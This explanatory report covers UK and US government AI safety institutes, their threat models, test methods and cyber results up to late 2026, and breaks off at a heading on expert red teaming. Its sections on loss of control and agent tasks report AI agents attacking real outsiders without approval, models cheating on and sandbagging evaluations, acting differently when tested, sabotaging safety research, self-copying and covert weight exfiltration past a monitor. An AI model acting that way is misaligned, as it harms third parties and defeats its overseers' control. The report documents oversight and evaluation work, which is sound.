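# Government safety tests and risk thresholds for frontier AI models

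## The government institutes and the task they have taken on

Since late 2023, several governments have run their own safety tests on the most capable AI models. They test for abilities that could do serious damage if misused, such as breaking into computer systems or giving expert help with chemical and biological weapons. They also look for behaviour that could take a model out of its operators' control. The tests are run by public bodies, most of which were first called "AI safety institutes". Few of these bodies can order a company to do anything. They have also taken on the task of helping to set thresholds beyond which a developer should not release a model without further protections.

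Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Which models qualify changes with every major release, and an institute has to guess which ones do before it has tested them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that its rule of thumb was to pick systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general abilities. It used the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide, since models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. AISI conceded that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

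### Why governments wanted their own testers

The UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Shortly before the summit, its paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks from frontier AI. The government had little evidence of its own on any of them. According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the ministry in charge, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems that November. Most of the work went on inside the leading AI companies, and no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. Developers also had no common standard of quality for such tests.

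A company that tests its own product has a financial interest in the results, and the department wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". AISI later pointed out that the conflict of interest begins before the results are reported, because whoever runs the tests also chooses which risks to test for.

The other reason was secrecy. To judge whether a model's advice on an attack matters, a tester needs to know what real attackers can already do and where they get stuck, and governments keep much of that knowledge classified. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions. This is probably the better of the two arguments for a state body, because a university or a non-profit can also be independent of the developers but does not normally see intelligence about hostile groups.

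The department had complained that outsiders could not check the companies' results. A year later Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, acknowledged in *Our First Year* (2024) that AISI could not publish all of its own results either, because they often contain sensitive material. Readers outside government therefore have to take part of the evidence on trust, whether it comes from the companies or from AISI.

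### AISI, the British institute

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. Its stated mission was to keep sudden advances in AI from surprising the UK and humanity. The government gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers.

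AISI is part of the department and has no separate legal existence. It says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. It evaluated 16 models in its first year. Ilott and Leung listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it on tests of their most advanced models.

On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government explained in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office.

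Kyle's statement that the institute's work "won't change" was not quite right. The founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to evaluate, but the 2025 announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI still studies how people could use AI systems to influence others' views, which was part of the older social agenda. Its programme has included tests for weapons-related knowledge, hacking and loss of control under both names.

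### CAISI, the American centre

The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute in the same month as its British counterpart, according to *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* (2025), an NBC News report. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has had three names.

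The second name dates from 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The third name follows a wider campaign over vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Hendrix recounted in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026). The body's official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and AISI was using that name by 12 October. NIST's list of the centre's announcements has items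 under all three names, and CAISI is still the familiar short form.

CAISI's mandate has changed much less than its name. Apart from "SI" in place of "AI", the current text is almost word for word what the Department of Commerce published in June 2025. CAISI is to work with industry on guidelines and voluntary standards for measuring and improving security, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, checks the latter for backdoors, and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". Loss of control, one of AISI's four original priorities, is not on the list.

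In 2026 CAISI assessed several Chinese models with published weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It also reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on testing models before and after release, as CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It has also published a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with their existing tools. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

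The mandate covers only unclassified testing. The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, gave the classified testing of models' cyber abilities to a group of security and finance officials. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, has a consulting role. The need for secret knowledge, which was an argument for creating AISI in Britain, has led the United States to turn to the NSA, at least for cyberattacks.

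### The Network

AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. By the end of that year, they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They were still working together in July 2026, when AISI listed a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities among its posts.

A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, grew out of a statement of intent that governments issued at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The summit also produced the first international pledges on thresholds. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. AISI listed the network's ten members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) as the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia.

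The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name. Members discussed a new name at a meeting in Canada in 2025, after the British and American institutes changed theirs, but some opposed it and the proposal failed, the head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. By December, the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), attributed the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The South Korean official gave Yoo much the same reason in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (2025). Yoo also reported that the UK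 had led the calls for the change. Australia, Canada and Singapore still each have an AI Safety Institute.

In July 2026 the Network finished its first joint guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), for third-party evaluators, who belong to neither the developer nor its customers. The members agree on measurement but still have separate national interests. In a February 2026 notice about the Network, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

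### Evaluator, standards body, regulator

None of the bodies described so far licenses AI models, though people often speak of the institutes as if they did. It is easy to confuse the jobs of evaluator, standards body and regulator. An evaluator measures something and reports the result. A standards body writes down an agreed way of measuring or building something, which others can usually choose whether to adopt. A regulator has the legal power to make demands and penalise refusal. With cars, a laboratory runs the crash test, a committee sets the test speed and the dummy's design, and a public authority can keep the car off the road.

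AISI evaluates AI models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said at the outset that AISI "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. Part of the reason is scientific, and legislation would not change it. In 2024 AISI judged the field too young for an outside test to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

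The other part is legal. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and Ilott and Leung looked forward to a statutory footing that would give AISI more power and independence. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, found that the government had not introduced the legislation and was relying on other means, such as summits and testing. AISI therefore sees unreleased models because their developers agree to show them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) called this a reliance on the companies' goodwill. The US government's goodwill matters too, since AISI's access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models survived a White House hold in autumn 2026, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Depending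 on this goodwill limits the independence that governments wanted from a public tester. AISI earns nothing from a model's success, but it could lose access to models if it fell out with the firms that supply them.

CAISI does the first two jobs: it evaluates models and, through NIST, helps to write standards, all on a voluntary basis. The June 2026 executive order also takes a voluntary approach. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the White House said that nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

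AISI has recently moved towards standards too. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but said it did not want to mandate them. It made this offer because, in its view, risks now emerge earlier, during development. This includes internal deployment, when the company that built a model uses it internally before or without releasing it publicly.

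The Network comes closest to being a standards body, although its guidance is not binding. A regulator holds one of its seats. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, represents the EU, according to the Australian government's account of a meeting in Vancouver.

### From a feared harm to a decision

If the institutes cannot decide on a release themselves, they have to give their results to someone who can, in a form that person can use. In 2024, AISI outlined how this might work, describing it as a longer-term ambition. Testers would first map the ways a model could lead to harm, then identify the abilities that would signal serious danger, and then decide in advance which test results would show that a model has them.

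A threat model is a written account of how an actor, or the AI itself, could use a model's abilities to cause a specific harm. It becomes a risk model once someone attaches probabilities and sizes of harm to its steps. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. Its result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. A threshold is a line set in advance at an amount of training computation, a dangerous ability or a level of risk, and crossing it should trigger some action. The decision is whether a company or government then releases the model, holds it back, or first adds safeguards. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as refusals, monitoring or restricted access.

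## Threat models: from a feared harm to something a test can measure

A high score on a set of hard programming problems doesn't show whether a model would make an attack on a power grid more likely. The attackers would also have to get into the network, understand the equipment and avoid detection, and they may already have tools that do the programming. Nobody can judge the danger from the score until someone has written down how the ability would lead to the harm. AISI wrote in its October 2024 essay on evaluation that without detailed risk modelling, it had no way to turn test results into assessments of risk.

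*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), explains that serious harm usually comes at the end of a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. The rest may require facilities, materials or a means of distribution, and existing controls on physical materials may affect the risk more than the model's capabilities do.

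### The parts of a threat model

A threat model names an actor, the means the actor uses, the steps to the harm, the step that now stops most people, and the harm itself. In romance fraud, for example, the actor might be one person with no technical training, the means might be a chatbot, and the harm might be the loss of a victim's savings. The steps run from choosing a target to collecting the money. Suppose most would-be fraudsters give up because they cannot keep up a false identity through months of conversation. The tester should then check whether a model can sustain a hundred such conversations, because that would help fraudsters far more than a better opening message.

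The U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to write a "threat profile" that records the actors, the chain of tasks, how relevant the model's abilities are to each task, and the harm. It covered barriers separately, in the step where developers estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. Barriers play a larger part in AISI's approach, which looks for abilities that would remove an obstacle now holding malicious actors back or open a new way of causing harm.

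Different actors face different barriers, so one ability can require several threat models. The American draft gives the example of automated searches for software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a state might use in different ways. A state can hire experts that a lone criminal cannot, so a model that replaces an expert helps the criminal more.

It is easy to write a plausible story of this kind about almost any ability. Goldstein and Sastry, researchers at Georgetown University and OpenAI, wrote that it is often unclear whether worries about malicious use misjudge how likely and severe it is. The American draft addresses this by basing threat profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and by counting only the marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools.

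### How AISI chose its risks and shaped its tests

In October 2024 AISI was working on four areas. Its misuse work concentrated on chemical, biological and cyber abilities, because the harm there could be especially large. Its work on societal impacts examined whether models can manipulate people's beliefs and whether their advice is safe. Its work on autonomous systems dealt with models that carry out sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight. The fourth area was testing safeguards. AISI said it chose the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and favoured areas where government has special expertise and where it would not duplicate others' work.

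These choices shape the tests. If the worry is an inexperienced person, AISI wants the test questions to show the same inexperience, and has suggested taking them from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. An expert's questions would measure help that a novice might never get. If the worry is a well-resourced attacker, the tester has to work harder to draw out the model's full ability.

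The tests also have to cover every relevant step. AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area didn't mean the model would score low in the others. The tests have to cover different kinds of help as well, because a model can supply a skill that the actor lacks or automate work that the actor could already do slowly.

Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a proxy, a harmless task that should require the same skills, such as finding a hidden marker in a computer system set up for the purpose. AISI wrote that it has to validate each proxy with clear evidence and experts in the field. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gave a more usable rule for teams that try to get past a model's safeguards: the proxy should be at least as easy as the real harm. A team that fails at the easier task would presumably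 fail at the harder one, so its failure is reassuring. If the proxy were harder than the real task, testers could clear a dangerous model. Success at the proxy is weaker evidence that the team could cause the real harm, which may need something the proxy left out.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, reorganised this work into six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research abilities that could also serve weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Criminal misuse, previously part of societal impacts, became its own domain, and AISI now developed its threat models for crime with the Home Office, national security bodies and the police. Safeguards moved to a separate programme on solutions. AISI admitted that its criminal misuse tests so far had used only text and single questions, and had measured only whether a model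 complied.

AISI's 2026 work, as listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, focused much more on what models do without being asked. AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and found them cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Some of its misuse work also turned to a different barrier, restrictions on who may use biological AI tools. In October AISI reported on whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from published papers, because an agent that can do so weakens any restriction on the original tool.

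### Fraud and cybercrime as a worked example

One AISI study covers every step from a feared crime to a score. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked how much text-based models help people who are planning three crimes: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive to trick staff into sending money or information, and identity theft.

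The researchers first looked for new model features that criminals might want, and settled on extended reasoning, which could help with long plans, and built-in web search. They then divided fraud into six stages, using British fraud law and records of real incidents:

1. planning and preparation
2. gathering information about the target
3. falsifying an identity, website or document
4. engaging the victim and carrying out the deception
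5. evading detection
6. scaling up to reach more victims

They left out offences such as fraud by abuse of position, because these depend on dealings between people and AI seemed unlikely to help with them. Police and policy officials reviewed the stages and helped choose the scenarios.

Each crime had three versions, one for a lone criminal with few technical skills, one for a lone criminal with programming or security knowledge, and one for an organised group. For each of these nine cases, the team wrote two sets of twelve questions, with an opening question and a follow-up for each stage. The first set stated the criminal purpose openly, and the second asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a security presentation. The team put the 216 questions to 14 models in various configurations and collected 20,088 graded results.

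An AI model graded the answers on two six-point scales that the researchers had developed with the experts. One scale measured how ready the material was for use in a crime, and the other measured how far the answer went beyond an ordinary web search. On the first scale, 88.5% of answers scored one or two, which means a refusal or generic information. On the second, 67.5% scored one or two. The innocent pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points on the first scale and 1.20 on the second.

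The type of criminal made very little difference to the scores, which counts against the idea that a test must imitate the actor. Mai and colleagues concluded that models respond mainly to what a person asks for and much less to how skilled the person seems. The scores may have differed so little partly because the questions were fixed in advance, whereas a skilled criminal's advantage probably lies in knowing what to ask next.

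A bigger weakness of the comparison with web search is that nobody ran the searches. Experts judged from experience what a criminal could have found without the model, which the researchers listed as a limitation of the study. This limitation matters more than most for a threat model, because an AI model adds risk only where it gives the actor something new.

AISI's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, went further than the paper by attributing the few high-scoring answers almost entirely to models with published weights and weakened or removed guardrails. The paper's figures do not support this for information. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored", or retrained to remove their guardrails, and 10.7% of their answers scored four or more for information, compared with 7.5% of all answers. The gap was much wider for ready-to-use material, at 22.5% compared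 with 5.6%.

The reassuring result is also old for this field, since the newest models in the study date from 2025. The researchers said top grades were rare because models could not yet carry out such tasks on their own. AISI reported that by May 2026 two models had carried out one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. The six stages and the scales are still usable, but someone would have to rerun the test and add the fake voices, images and video that it left out.

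### The American guidance

The US government's main public text on misuse threat models is the January 2025 draft guide. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, described it as a second draft, revised after comments from more than 70 experts on a July 2024 version. The new draft put more emphasis on marginal risk and added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse.

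Under the voluntary guide, developers should write threat profiles before they train a model, forecasting its abilities from similar models already in use. For each profile, they should estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm, considering how many malicious actors there may be, what those actors want, and how well society could defend itself. After release, developers should compare their predictions with what happened. Few threat models get that kind of check, and it would be valuable for companies to do it.

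The guide has never been finalised. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and in late November 2026 NIST's list of the centre's announcements showed no version after the second draft. The centre, now called CAISSI, has since worked on narrower documents. Its latest draft, the uplift guide announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers the comparison that AISI's fraud study lacked.

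The guide also covers only deliberate misuse. In its comments, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) accepted that limit but called misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, an equally important concern. It urged NIST to write guidance on misalignment too.

### When the model is the adversary

Testers have to find out different things for loss of control than for fraud, because in a loss-of-control threat model the AI is the actor as well as the means of causing harm.

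A fraudster may lack skill or time, but a model running inside a company faces the company's own controls, such as monitoring and access limits. AISI therefore borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. Fault tree analysis starts from a feared outcome and works backwards through the failures that could combine to produce it. System-theoretic process analysis looks at how one part of a system controls another and where that control could fail. AISI then splits each dangerous ability into smaller ones and builds tests for them. It made 50 tasks to test whether a model can copy itself across the internet. One of them tests whether a model can secretly copy out a set of model weights while doing a legitimate job, with a second model watching for signs of trouble.

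The method carries over well up to this point, but less well to motive. Police know that fraudsters want money, and they have case files on how fraudsters try to get it. There is little comparable record for AI models, so AISI has to test what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The behaviour may be rare, and AISI said it would need new techniques to sample it.

Loss-of-control tests also differ from misuse tests, such as AISI's questions to a chatbot about romance scams, because the adversary is the model being tested. It may recognise the test and underperform on purpose. AISI also listed the possibilities that a model might misbehave only after the date when testing would normally end, or so rarely that a small sample misses it.

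American agencies distinguish this case from misuse. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST CAISSI, NSA SISC and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. Because the definition depends on who gave the instruction, investigators can apply it without settling whether a model has goals.

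AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without its approval. It later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took similar actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Incidents and simulations like these provide early cases to work from, although a simulation is weaker evidence of what a model would do elsewhere.

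### Unforeseen risks and the missing setting

A tester who works from a list of threat models will mostly find the harms on that list. This problem is worse for general-purpose models, because people use them in ways their developers never considered. The fraud study picked its scenarios partly because the crimes were already common. That is sensible for the police, but it will not reveal a crime that only AI makes practical.

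The institutes respond by keeping the list open to new threats. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to plan how they would add new threat profiles, and AISI lets experts explore a model with only a broad goal, such as making a lot of money. These safeguards still depend on someone noticing the new risk. AISI came across its agents' attacks on outsiders during a routine cyber test, which supports reading test records closely and shows that a serious risk can appear in a test designed to measure something else.

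The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raised a different objection in 2024: tests of a model on its own ignore the setting in which people use it. The same model may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another that connects it to a payment system. Both governments' testers accept this objection. The American draft states that misuse risk does not depend on the model alone, and AISI wrote that outside factors make risk hard to assess from tests of the system alone.

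A good threat model partly answers this objection because it specifies the setting. Under the American draft, developers should consider physical controls and society's defences, and test the model both on its own and inside a finished product. This works when an identifiable actor follows a sequence of steps, but it works badly for harms that build up from ordinary use. AISI's examples of such harms include AI tools undermining learning in schools and interacting agents destabilising financial services, and it has set up a Societal Resilience team to monitor how people use AI in such settings. For harms of this kind the objection seems right, and much of what a test cannot measure will have to be observed after release.

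### Why much of the work stays secret

Publishing a finished threat model for a serious attack would show an attacker which step to work on and what help to look for. The model may also draw on intelligence about particular groups. AISI raised both concerns when it wrote that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. Its 2025 agenda lists dual-use science as a domain but gives no details of the work.

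Even for fraud, Mai and colleagues withheld the detailed account of how AI could assist at each of the six stages. They share the questions, full grading scales and code only with verified researchers who ask. Although the stages are public, other readers cannot learn which one AISI thinks stops most criminals or check that the questions test that stage.

When a threat model is secret, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes. A technically sound test can still measure the wrong step or use a proxy that has little to do with the real task. Partial disclosure can expose gaps. The fraud paper describes the researchers' method, so anyone can see that they never measured the web-search baseline. A similar gap in AISI's unpublished work on dual-use science would be visible only to people with access. AISI also wants developers to trust its results without learning its full testing methods, and in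 2024 it was still working out with them how much it needed to share.

The American draft suggests a compromise in which developers would record how they chose their threat profiles and why they think the list is complete, then decide how much to publish and how much to show only to national security authorities. The institutes could do the same with their own threat models, and let outside reviewers with security clearances check the parts they cannot publish.

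## Evaluations: what each kind of test measures

After finishing a threat model, a tester has to choose a kind of test. AISI puts written questions to a model, gives it tasks to carry out on a computer, has specialists probe it by hand, and measures whether people do better with its help than without it. AISI also attacks the model's safeguards. The methods that take fewer resources test more broadly but are less like what an attacker would do.

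A score also has to be compared with something to be meaningful. Getting 60% on a set of biology questions could be a poor result or better than most biologists would manage, depending on how hard the questions are. The AI Security Institute therefore works out a baseline for each test, using experts, non-experts or other leading models. When it uses human volunteers, it has to decide whether they can use the internet, how much time they get and how to motivate them. Volunteers who are bored and have no internet access will set a low baseline, which makes a model look more impressive by comparison.

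Other models are a cheaper baseline, and CAISI has compared Chinese systems against them. It tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST reported that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. Such a ranking helps a government track a rival, but it is much less useful for judging danger, because a model that trails the leaders may already be capable enough for an attacker.

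### Question sets

In the cheapest tests, a program sends a model hundreds of questions. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but AISI also uses open-ended questions because they give a fuller picture of the model's knowledge. Another AI model marks the answers using a rubric, in which specialists have listed what a correct answer must contain. AISI calibrates this automatic marking with scores from human experts.

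The main public results are in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of tests on more than 30 systems. AISI used private sets of over 280 questions each in biology and chemistry, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored 60% higher than they did in relative terms, which works out at about 61% of the marks.

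AISI separately tested troubleshooting, where the model has to work out why an experiment has gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. The first model overtook them in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model AISI tested did better, the best by almost 90%. On questions with photographs, such as a picture of a contaminated dish, models did not overtake experts until mid-2025.

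In a longer written task, the model writes a full protocol, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. AI graders mark it from one to ten, and a protocol marked below five lacks at least one essential component. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI checked some of them in a real laboratory, so for this test there is at least some evidence that the marks reflect whether a protocol works.

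High scores on these tests show that a model has specialist knowledge and can apply it on paper, but not that a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory. The novice would have to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the remedy by hand. AISI warned in 2024 against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and used them to help decide where to focus more expensive tests. A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the testers failed to elicit it.

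### Agent tasks

An agent task requires the model to do something rather than explain it. Testers put the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, run programs and correct its own errors. Many of AISI's cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, the searches for a hidden marker that also serve as proxies. Scoring is automatic because the model either returns the marker or doesn't, and the usual measure is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. To compare the model with humans, testers use the experience or time a person would need to complete the task.

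AISI reports that models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023, and that the best models completed half two years later. In 2025 it tested the first model that could do any of the expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time doubled roughly every eight months, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour or more in late 2023, but succeeded over 40% of the time by mid-2025.

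These scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. After AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

AISI's tests of autonomy include RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of self-copying skills. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best on simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence, undetected.

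A separate question is whether a model would try any of this unprompted. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model reasoning openly about doing so, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

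That reassurance lasted about eight months, until AISI disclosed in August 2026 that its agents had attacked outsiders. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. More realistic agent tests can do more damage if the agent leaves the intended target. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluations at the end of September, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing its test design.

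### The cyber results of 2026

By February 2026 AISI had revised its estimate of how fast AI cyber ability was growing. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. The new figure uses a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes, measured by how long a human expert would take. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin.

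The direction of this trend is fairly secure. The pre-Mythos doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and software-task data from METR, a research non-profit, imply 4.2 months. The exact task lengths are much less certain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, so the test can no longer measure how good these models are, even with the cap on computation that AISI used to keep results comparable.

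Single tasks also don't test whether a model can link many steps together, so AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a small company's network and needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level single tasks but completed the range in only three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

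Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The failure revealed little about the model's ability to attack industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems. A newer version of the same model completed the range a few weeks later. A test result applies only to the version tested, and a developer can change the version without changing the model's name.

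AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The range had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

In July AISI and CAISI ran several of these tests on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before the company was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models and with GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

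The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model must turn a given flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes called their findings preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements had limited the tests they could run, and its overall cyber rating was based on this benchmark alone.

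AISI's newest range partly addresses the objection that its simulated networks are too easy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) describes the range, a company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into the network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. The table gives the results on all three ranges.

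| Simulated network | Model | Attacks completed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | July 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
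| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before, according to Constantin. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

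The models' ability is now hard to dispute, but the risk is less clear. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get from them. Constantin also cited a misconfiguration as a caveat. If an attacker obtained an unprotected model this capable, the cost would hardly be an obstacle.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* discusses a sceptical argument about the earlier models. GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts of damage, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong, since attackers may lack access or motive, and defenders can use the same models.

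### Expert red teaming

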